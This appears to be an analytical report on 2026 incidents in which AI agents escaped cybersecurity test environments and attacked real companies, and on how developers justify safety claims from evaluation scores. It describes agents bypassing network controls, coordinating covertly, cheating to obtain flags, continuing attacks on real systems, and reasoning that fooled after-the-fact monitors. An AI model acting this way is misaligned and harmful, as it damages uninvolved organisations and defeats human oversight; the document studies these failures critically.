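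Nobody knows the catch rate, because measuring it directly would take some models already known to be dangerous and others known to be safe. Specialists can disagree about how much the same test would catch. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with much of it but doubted the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment, which is meant to detect misbehaviour. METR pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more that nobody had found.

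## What incidents in 2026 showed that scores did not

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Nobody planned these incidents as experiments, so they can't show how often models do this, but even one is enough to show that it can happen. The investigations that followed also revealed facts about the tests that no published score contains.

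### Four developers, one summer

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents (copies of a model working with software tools) got onto the internet despite controls meant to prevent it, exchanged messages, and attacked outside companies. The main victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

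Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had also reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day. It blamed the models' behaviour and its own safeguards, and later wrote that the incident "should never have occurred".

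Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models in six of those runs had broken into three real organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that had built the environments. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the test set-up and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

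Meta's case became public in early August. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another firm's systems and made changes there. Meta confirmed a breach and, as CTV News reports, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had inadvertently given the model internet access. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

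Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test of its cyber capabilities by Irregular. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google confirmed the intrusions only on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google said it had not disclosed them because the model did no damage and in each case stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model "acted appropriately". Google blamed the testing partner's misconfiguration, as did Moon (2026) in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

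Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because these three companies had not invited anyone, while a company that runs a bug bounty invites the hackers and tells them what they may test.

### Skill, conduct and containment

The intrusions revealed nothing new about how well the models could hack. OpenAI's models had between them produced a correct answer at least once for 700 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Such a score indicates whether a model can break into a system it has permission to attack, but not whether it leaves other systems alone. Two models could get the same score even if one stayed inside the exercise and the other broke into a stranger's server whenever it got stuck.

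Something similar happened in July. OpenAI found that most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag for their task by cheating. Some had read online that the benchmark also checks whether the solver used the intended flaw, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't include the check, so the attacks didn't improve the agents' scores. Someone who looked only at the results would have seen just how many tasks were solved.

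The hardest questions seem to have made the problem worse. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have no known solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. This is awkward for test designers, who need hard questions to keep a benchmark from saturating, because a model has only bad options when a task has no honest solution and stopping is not rewarded.

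The message board also made the scores less reliable as measures of each agent's skill. Agents that were supposed to work separately shared discoveries and divided up the work, so a solved task might reflect the efforts of many agents. But testing one agent in isolation would have underestimated what a group could do.

Developers can test a model's conduct as well as its skill, and Anthropic and OpenAI did so after the incidents. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT.

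Neither result is a direct measure of real-world risk. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. As OpenAI's comparison illustrates, a reassuring result for the public product doesn't cover the same model running inside the company without the product's protections.

Anthropic audited its models' behaviour before release, but it admits that the audits did not warn of misconduct this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved without going outside its scope.

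A score can't show whether a test environment is sealed, because that depends on the equipment and the people who configured it. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July. Checking every route to the internet before the tests began and watching the logs in real time would both have helped.

OpenAI had more warning. In late May, staff saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The company also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised by the lack of real-time monitoring at the companies involved.

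OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring knowing about the incident. In Anthropic's equivalent test, new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a separate set that reviews models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and these monitors treated this as true.

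### Who controlled which part

In the Anthropic case, Anthropic supplied the models, ran them without their usual cyber safeguards, and told them they were offline. Its contractor, Irregular, built the environment and chose the fictional company's name. Either could have checked the internet connection. ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular also operated the environments in Meta's case and in a separate OpenAI incident. Including Google's case, four developers had relied on the firm.

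A contractor's mistake doesn't settle how much responsibility the developer bears, even if Meta's explanation is accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that testing without safeguards is safe only if the environment is properly contained, and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. A developer that removes those safeguards for testing is relying on containment, so it has every reason to inspect the environment, even if someone else built it.

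On their way to Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer's configuration was at fault and that the platform itself had not been compromised (reproduced in Willison, 2026). His statement and OpenAI's account of its own failings can both be true. With so many parties involved, each can accurately describe someone else's mistake, and none has to explain the whole event.

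Irregular's own account did little to clarify the cause. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the company blamed the clash of company names on "human oversight", but also argued that the real company's web address was not widely known, and noted that new addresses can come to match fictional ones after a test is written. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that these are three different causes: a faulty process, an unavoidable limitation, and bad timing. Irregular would be much more to blame for the first than for the other two.

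The post also gave no total number of incidents, using words like "several" and "a handful". Irregular has since said that it notified all the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably knew about the Gemini intrusions when it published the post in August. The public did not hear of them until weeks later, so the public record in August showed three affected developers instead of four. Confidentiality agreements with clients might explain the omission.

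The UK AI Security Institute was more forthcoming about unauthorised activity in its own tests that summer. It named the models, stated how many incidents there were and when it had detected them, and committed to an independent review. (Its case was different in one respect. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately.)

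### How the explanations changed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, the models attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat optimistic because its most recent model had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. It now thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that the models had acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude wrote. Researchers tested the July explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that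 the environment was real had little effect on what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The model that had stopped was also rerun, and it carried on attacking in most of the new runs, so the July result may have been luck. Google's claim that Gemini acted appropriately calls for similar caution because it rests on three intrusions. A model that stops only half the time has a one in eight chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of stopping in all three.

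The reported facts had become more serious, as had the interpretation. Anthropic's first search had missed transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its July post said that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The September summary of the same incident says that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

OpenAI's account also changed. In July it named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. In August it attributed the breach mainly to a research model that it had never intended to release. An early explanation, repeated by Fortune (2026), was that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. The August investigation found that many already had the answers, and that OpenAI's training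 had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. On the day OpenAI published these findings, its technical report, as quoted by Axios, said that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post said "should have", which comes much closer to admitting fault.

Revisions like these aren't a sign of bad faith. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that dated corrections preserve what a company knew at each point, and that the failure would be to change the claims silently. Anthropic published six days after finding its three incidents, and says the haste limited its analysis. But a regulator or customer who stopped reading in July would have been left with an explanation that the company no longer holds.

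Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called decisions by OpenAI's leadership "reckless".

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested these allegations, and these cases were not necessarily all successful attacks. If the higher count is right, roughly two-thirds of the cases were missing from the public record.

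The complaint also covers an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls. It alleges that OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. In August, the company had said that staff should pause any activity that triggered one of the most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that category and the allegation is accurate, OpenAI broke its new rule within a month.

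The state is asking for an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each entity would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the fine.

### How much weight the incidents can bear

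Nobody can calculate an industry-wide failure rate, because there is no industry-wide count of tests that passed without incident. Anthropic's July figures come closest, at six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The total consists of runs in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet, and the rate may be this low because most of them gave the model no opening or no reason to look for one. The figures don't show how often a model attacks outsiders once it is stuck and has a way to reach them, which would be a more useful rate.

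Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring, although Anthropic relied on one of its own models, Claude, to look for its models' misconduct in the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the first two disclosures, made within nine days, did not establish an industry pattern. More have followed, but they aren't independent of one another. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all came from environments run by a single contractor, Irregular, so they may be as much evidence about the contractor as about the models. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have looked for them.

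Most of the details also come from the companies. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI, but their team was on site for six days and could not query the main model or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

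A defender of the companies could reply that this is what testing is for. The behaviour came to light during evaluations, not customer use, and OpenAI has called the July incident a "warning shot". This defence has considerable merit, because a company that never gave its models hard cyber tasks would have had no incident to report but would also have known less about them.

The tests were designed to measure hacking skill, and their scores did not reveal the intrusions. Hugging Face discovered one when it noticed an intruder. Anthropic found others when it reread old transcripts after another company's announcement, and the first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Google learned from its contractor two months later. The testing itself also harmed organisations that had no part in it. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*,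 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, has concluded that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can do damage during training or internal tests. Even a full set of pre-release scores would come too late to prevent that damage.

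## How developers turn scores into safety claims

Developers still use pre-release scores to justify releasing a model, and they publish a version of their reasoning in safety frameworks and model reports. Because the companies write these documents themselves, the documents are better evidence of how a company argues than of whether it is right.

### The argument from low scores

The simplest argument for a release has four steps:

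1. The model scored low on a proxy for a dangerous task.
2. Therefore it can't do the proxy task.
3. Therefore it lacks the dangerous capability.
4. Therefore releasing it is acceptable.

Every "therefore" needs a premise that the score doesn't provide.

A developer who concludes from a low score that a model can't do a task is assuming that the testers got the model's best performance. Refusals can make that assumption false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, says that refusals could lower the results on several biology tests. Anthropic took some of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, but even that version occasionally refused.

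A developer who concludes that a model is harmless because it failed a proxy test is assuming that any model able to give dangerous help would have passed. That assumption is doubtful for ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench that tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Epoch AI points out that a real attacker can look up the correct protocol. A model could therefore fail this test and still help that attacker with everything else.

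Concluding that a release is acceptable is the most demanding step. The developer must have identified every serious route to harm, and must assume that nobody will later make the model much more capable with better tools or extra training. It must also decide that the remaining risk is small enough, but testing the model can't determine how much risk the public should bear.

If every dangerous model would score high on a test, a model that scores low isn't dangerous. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because harmless models might score high too. In a June 2025 review of eight AI companies' biology tests, Epoch AI likewise considered low scores a good sign and high scores highly ambiguous.

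Leading models no longer get low scores on many of these tests, so their developers need a different argument.

### What developers argue when scores are high

Developers can respond to a high score by arguing that the test overstates the danger. Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, and the model scored within the range the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but the company knew before the test that the targets would be simulated, and it's not clear that it would have discounted a low score for the same reason.

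Anthropic sometimes discounts reassuring results. On a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past suppliers' safety screening, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. The company plans to drop the test because its automatic grading can reject workable designs and accept ones that would never produce a functioning virus.

A developer can also leave the question of capability open and add safeguards as a precaution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons, and it added stricter protections. Epoch AI thought the precaution was largely justified, even though it didn't consider the existing tests strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons. The two judgements are compatible because the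 tests hadn't shown that models couldn't do so either.

Once a developer has safeguards in place, its case for releasing a model depends on whether they work. Anthropic says it may then spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. This saves effort, but the public may get less evidence about a capability just as models become better at it.

Safeguards can also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change may not have made the model more dangerous if most of the blocked requests were harmless. But anyone who then judged the model's safety from its launch documents would have relied on an outdated description of the filters.

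When tests are no longer informative, developers rely on expert judgement. Anthropic has a threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of the automated tests for this threshold, so Anthropic didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. Its main evidence that the model couldn't replace staff was the staff's daily experience of working with it. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research that it could attribute to AI, but it removed many of the underlying measures from the public version of its August risk report.

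In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi criticized an earlier decision of this kind, saying that the tests were fully saturated and "they're going on vibes". This is a little harsh, because watching a model do real research work addresses the question more directly than another short test would. But outsiders can't repeat the exercise or see the failures that persuaded the staff.

### What readers could check in 2025

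Readers need to know how a developer ran its tests to assess any of these arguments. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model reports with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. The reports, all from spring 2025, covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the researchers separately rated each item as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then discussed the disagreements and invited the companies to object.

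For each of 23 criteria, the researchers took the best disclosure from any of the three reports. They found at least partial information for 16 criteria and full information for eight. Disclosure for individual tests was much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

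All three reports omitted the same seven criteria. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what concrete findings would have proved its conclusion wrong. The last omission is the most serious because it leaves readers unable to tell whether any result would have changed the company's conclusion.

Two of the examples that Reed and colleagues give show how much a missing detail can matter:

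- OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which looks like no progress. It had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio ran the test in its usual format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.
- Google DeepMind compared Gemini with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When the researchers added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. (This flatters Gemini on the virology test, where the experts had taken the harder format.)

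The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the industry as a whole was probably less open. But the companies wrote them before STREAM existed, and McCaslin was applying a standard she had helped create. The findings are also now dated. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 gives time limits and token budgets for some of its biology tests, which helps with elicitation, one of the weak points in 2025. Companies still differ. In April 2026, thezvi's *GPT 5.5* called OpenAI's report on that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

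Epoch AI's review of the eight companies over the same period found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and its smaller counterpart. Automatically marked question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

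These benchmarks were the easiest evidence to interpret because readers could usually look at example questions. Epoch AI had to take most of the other results on trust. A company that relied less on standard tests could therefore have better evidence that was harder to check.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

A framework could supply the premise about acceptable risk by stating in advance how much risk the company will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such commitments in 12 companies' frameworks, scoring each on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

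They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if copying the best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The 54% is more damaging to the companies than the median. Arguing that AI is too new for aviation's standards is a weaker excuse for a low score when a competitor has already made the missing commitments. The excuse is strongest for risk analysis, where even the combined best practice scored 39%.

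Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them, and most use phrases such as "may consider" for major actions like pausing development. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If each company may release a model that adds little to the danger its rivals already pose, they can all move towards greater danger without any company breaking its policy.

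Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies, not what the companies did or how well they did it, and acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective. Most of them worked for SaferAI, and the model framework they scored companies against came from earlier work by one of them. Companies have since revised their policies, so the individual scores are out of date. The gap they found in the argument is easier to check, because a reader can look in any framework for a stated limit on risk.

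### How Anthropic decided on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, gives an example of a threshold decision. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the scarce, world-leading experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

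Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gives two reasons for the second part: the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The decision therefore leans heavily on the evidence about the earlier model, which Anthropic had published three weeks before:

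| Evidence on Mythos 5.1 | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Standard benchmark | 58%, against 22.1% for experts |
| Two long virology tasks | Purpose-built test | 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable |
| Getting DNA past screening | Purpose-built test | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Purpose-built test | Above the 75th percentile of human participants on design and the 90th on prediction |
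| Predicting whether virus shells will assemble | Purpose-built test | Better than a specialised protein model |
| Attempts by specialists to plan an attack | Expert judgement | Biologists' median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4 |
| Exercise in defending a crop from an engineered disease | Purpose-built test with expert grading | Graders couldn't reliably tell specialist teams from generalist ones |

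Developers do not base safety claims on general exams such as MMLU. The only test that many of them use for this is the virology test, which is relevant to CB-1.

Even for CB-1, the decision is partly a precaution. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 report, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it says that this is hard to establish with full confidence and that the model "may" cross the threshold. Someone who reads only the summary will draw a firmer conclusion than the tests support.

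Anthropic describes success at the RNA and virus-shell tasks as necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences and predicting how they behave. Failure on these automated tests would therefore have been a good reason to think that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, but success could not show that it met CB-2. The model did well, which left the question to the human evaluators.

The experts described a model that rarely produced new ideas and tended to accept whatever framing the user supplied. It sometimes misrepresented published findings, and it gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses. No expert gave it a 4, the score for matching a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that these faults prevented the model from replacing scarce expertise, though it admits they may have been worse in the helpful-only version the experts used.

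The crop exercise points somewhat the other way. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using AI models. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This is the sort of result one would expect as models approached CB-2, although it falls short of replacing a world-leading specialist, and five teams are too few to settle the matter.

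*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2. Its main criticism is that the decision depends on a few people, possibly fewer than ten. Only three experts rated the model on chemical weapons. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With so few ratings, a different choice of expert could have changed the overall assessment considerably.

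The review also suggests that elicitation may have been weak in the RNA task. People had up to two or three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. At the wages the review quotes, $150 to $250 an hour, two to three hours of a person's time would cost $300 to $750. That is 6 to 15 times the model's budget, not counting its computing hardware, though the review's own estimate is 2 to 10 times. Cost is a crude measure of effort, but Anthropic found that the model improved when it had more time, twice the tokens and reports from earlier attempts.

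### A verdict that depends on earlier verdicts

In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to the copy of its report at *Claude Fable 5*. The company added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On 1 September, it found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 and kept the same verdict. Three weeks later, it reached the same verdict on Opus 5.5 because that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.

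Comparisons like these save work and are reasonable when two models are alike. But small differences can accumulate across successive models. If the first model was close to a risk threshold, a later one could cross it even if each model differed little from the one before. Anthropic partly guards against this by checking models for specific weaknesses, but finding that "several" remain does not show whether others have disappeared.

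The CB-2 threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party tracker of company policies, says that CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The current wording, about replacing world-leading specialists, seems harder to meet. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing its best member might have met the old description but not the new one. Anthropic calls the revision a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes.

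Choosing safeguards also requires judgement. On the older version of Anthropic's virology test, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. After the company updated the testing software, the ranking reversed, with Opus 5 at 55% and Mythos 5 at 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, yet it gave only Mythos 5 the expanded biological safeguards, so it must have relied on other evidence that Mythos 5 was more dangerous.

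Opus 5.5 also has the expanded safeguards, which reduce the harm from a mistake about CB-2 if they hold. Outside testing offers less protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the model's external evaluators, but METR (2026) examined only the model's effect on AI research and did not aim to verify any of Anthropic's thresholds.

### Why a Critical label changes the argument

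OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, that level calls for a halt to development.

A developer that accepts that its model has a dangerous capability can no longer use low scores to argue that the model is safe. It has to show instead that its safeguards keep attackers from using the capability and that the model stays contained inside the company. A hacking benchmark can't show either. The developer can also hardly claim after an attack that it had no warning from its tests.

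Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in Anthropic's report, but Anthropic says it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the testers looked. Anthropic also set its filters to block more than it thinks is currently necessary, as a margin against jailbreaks.

Each company defines its own thresholds, so the labels don't show which model's hacking abilities are more dangerous. A company loses time and money if it wrongly says a model has crossed a threshold, but it exposes other people to the risk if it wrongly says the model hasn't.

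### Secrecy and judgement

The title of the forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* is largely fair to the 2025 reports, because readers couldn't tell what would have counted against the conclusions. The criticism is harder to apply to the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, because critics who examined the public evidence reached the same conclusion as the company.

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A full answer key for a weapons test could help an attacker, and published questions can end up in a later model's training data. But publishing a single example with the hazardous parts removed would avoid most of these risks. STREAM allows a company to keep sensitive details private if a third party vouches for them.

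Much of what companies left out of their evaluation reports in 2025 would not have been dangerous to publish. When Anthropic tested how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, it set its threshold for serious concern at five times the score of people using only the internet. Epoch AI noticed that those people had scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%. This makes sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't stated the maximum score, even though knowing it would not have helped an attacker.

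The case for judgement is stronger than the case for a fixed rule based on scores. Anthropic argues that its automated tests are short and narrow, so they may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive. A rule based only on the virology score would also treat all models that beat the experts the same way, whether or not they could help anyone in a laboratory. Judgement has sometimes made the company more cautious too. For example, it added protections to Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them.

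The developer judging whether a model is safe also wants to release it. Epoch AI notes that companies have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find, and outsiders will have more trouble spotting bias in an overall impression than in a score. A developer could reduce this problem, without basing its decision solely on a benchmark, by publishing before testing begins the findings that would change its mind, such as two independent experts rating the model as equal to a world-leading specialist. This would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and it would prevent the company from deciding what the ratings mean after seeing them.

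## How following the usual practice changes who is blamed

A developer can publish its scores, explain its reasoning and still release a model that someone uses to do serious harm. People then have to decide whether the developer did wrong, and many will want to know whether it tested the model in the usual way. Take the hypothetical hospital whose computers an attacker shut down with a model's help. The developer's use of standard tests could soften the blame in four steps:

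1. Most developers run the same tests, so running them becomes the yardstick of reasonable care.
2. The model passes and the attack happens anyway. Any other developer would have missed the danger too, so the failure looks like a gap in the field's knowledge, and nobody treats it as one company's fault.
3. The company's duty shrinks. Instead of having to prevent harm, it has to show that it ran the tests.
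4. Responsibility spreads. The test's authors left out the right questions, the evaluator ran it without noticing, and the regulator accepted the result.

Companies that follow the usual practice can be treated leniently without anyone acting in bad faith, and some of that leniency is fair. A company that did everything anyone knew how to do has a better excuse than one that did nothing. But the excuse may work about as well when the tests were never likely to find the danger, as long as everyone else was using them.

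Keynes, in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), saw the same incentive among professional investors. An investor who goes against the crowd and loses money in the short run can expect harsh criticism, so "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". For a developer, the unconventional choice might be to drop a popular benchmark and spend the money on a laboratory trial. If a disaster followed, critics would ask why the company had skipped the test that everyone else ran.

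### Mock jurors and unusual choices

Keynes gave no data to support his remark, but *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Prentice and Koehler, 2003) reports two experiments on whether people judge someone less harshly for failing in the usual way.

In the first study, 211 students at the University of Texas read about a malpractice case in which a cancer patient had died. Her specialist had either kept her on her existing treatment or switched her to another, and the treatment he chose was either conventional or unconventional. In every version, three credible experts testified that the other treatment would have given her a normal, cancer-free life, and the defence replied that nobody could be certain. The students gave individual verdicts and then deliberated in groups of three to six.

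In the second experiment, 92 people judged a financial adviser whose client had inherited shares worth $1 million, which fell to $300,000 within a year. The shares were either conventional and widely owned or unconventional and less widely owned, and the adviser had either bought them for the client or left them in place.

| Case | Who judged | Found negligence after a conventional choice | Found negligence after an unconventional choice |
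|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor switched the treatment | Individuals | 48% | 68% |
| Doctor kept the treatment | Individuals | 50% | 62% |
| Both medical versions | 65 juries | 50% | 76% |
| Adviser replaced the shares | Individuals | 45% | 68% |
| Adviser kept the shares | Individuals | 48% | 57% |

Whether or not the doctor had acted made almost no difference (58% against 56%), but the word "unconventional" did make a difference. Jurors who read it were also more likely to agree that the doctor had caused the death, even though the expert evidence about the cause was the same. They didn't report more anger or disgust than the other jurors, so outrage probably isn't the explanation.

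Prentice and Koehler suggest that an unusual choice makes it easy to think "if only". A juror can more easily picture a doctor who tried something odd using the ordinary treatment instead than picture a doctor who used the ordinary treatment trying something odd. They also think jurors judge what is sensible by what other people do.

The evidence about the adviser is weaker than the paper implies. If the groups were equal in size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between these rounded percentages more than 10% of the time, but the paper puts the probability below 3%. The responsibility ratings are more convincing. On a scale from 1 to 7, jurors rated the adviser's responsibility at 4.7 for unconventional shares and 3.7 for conventional ones.

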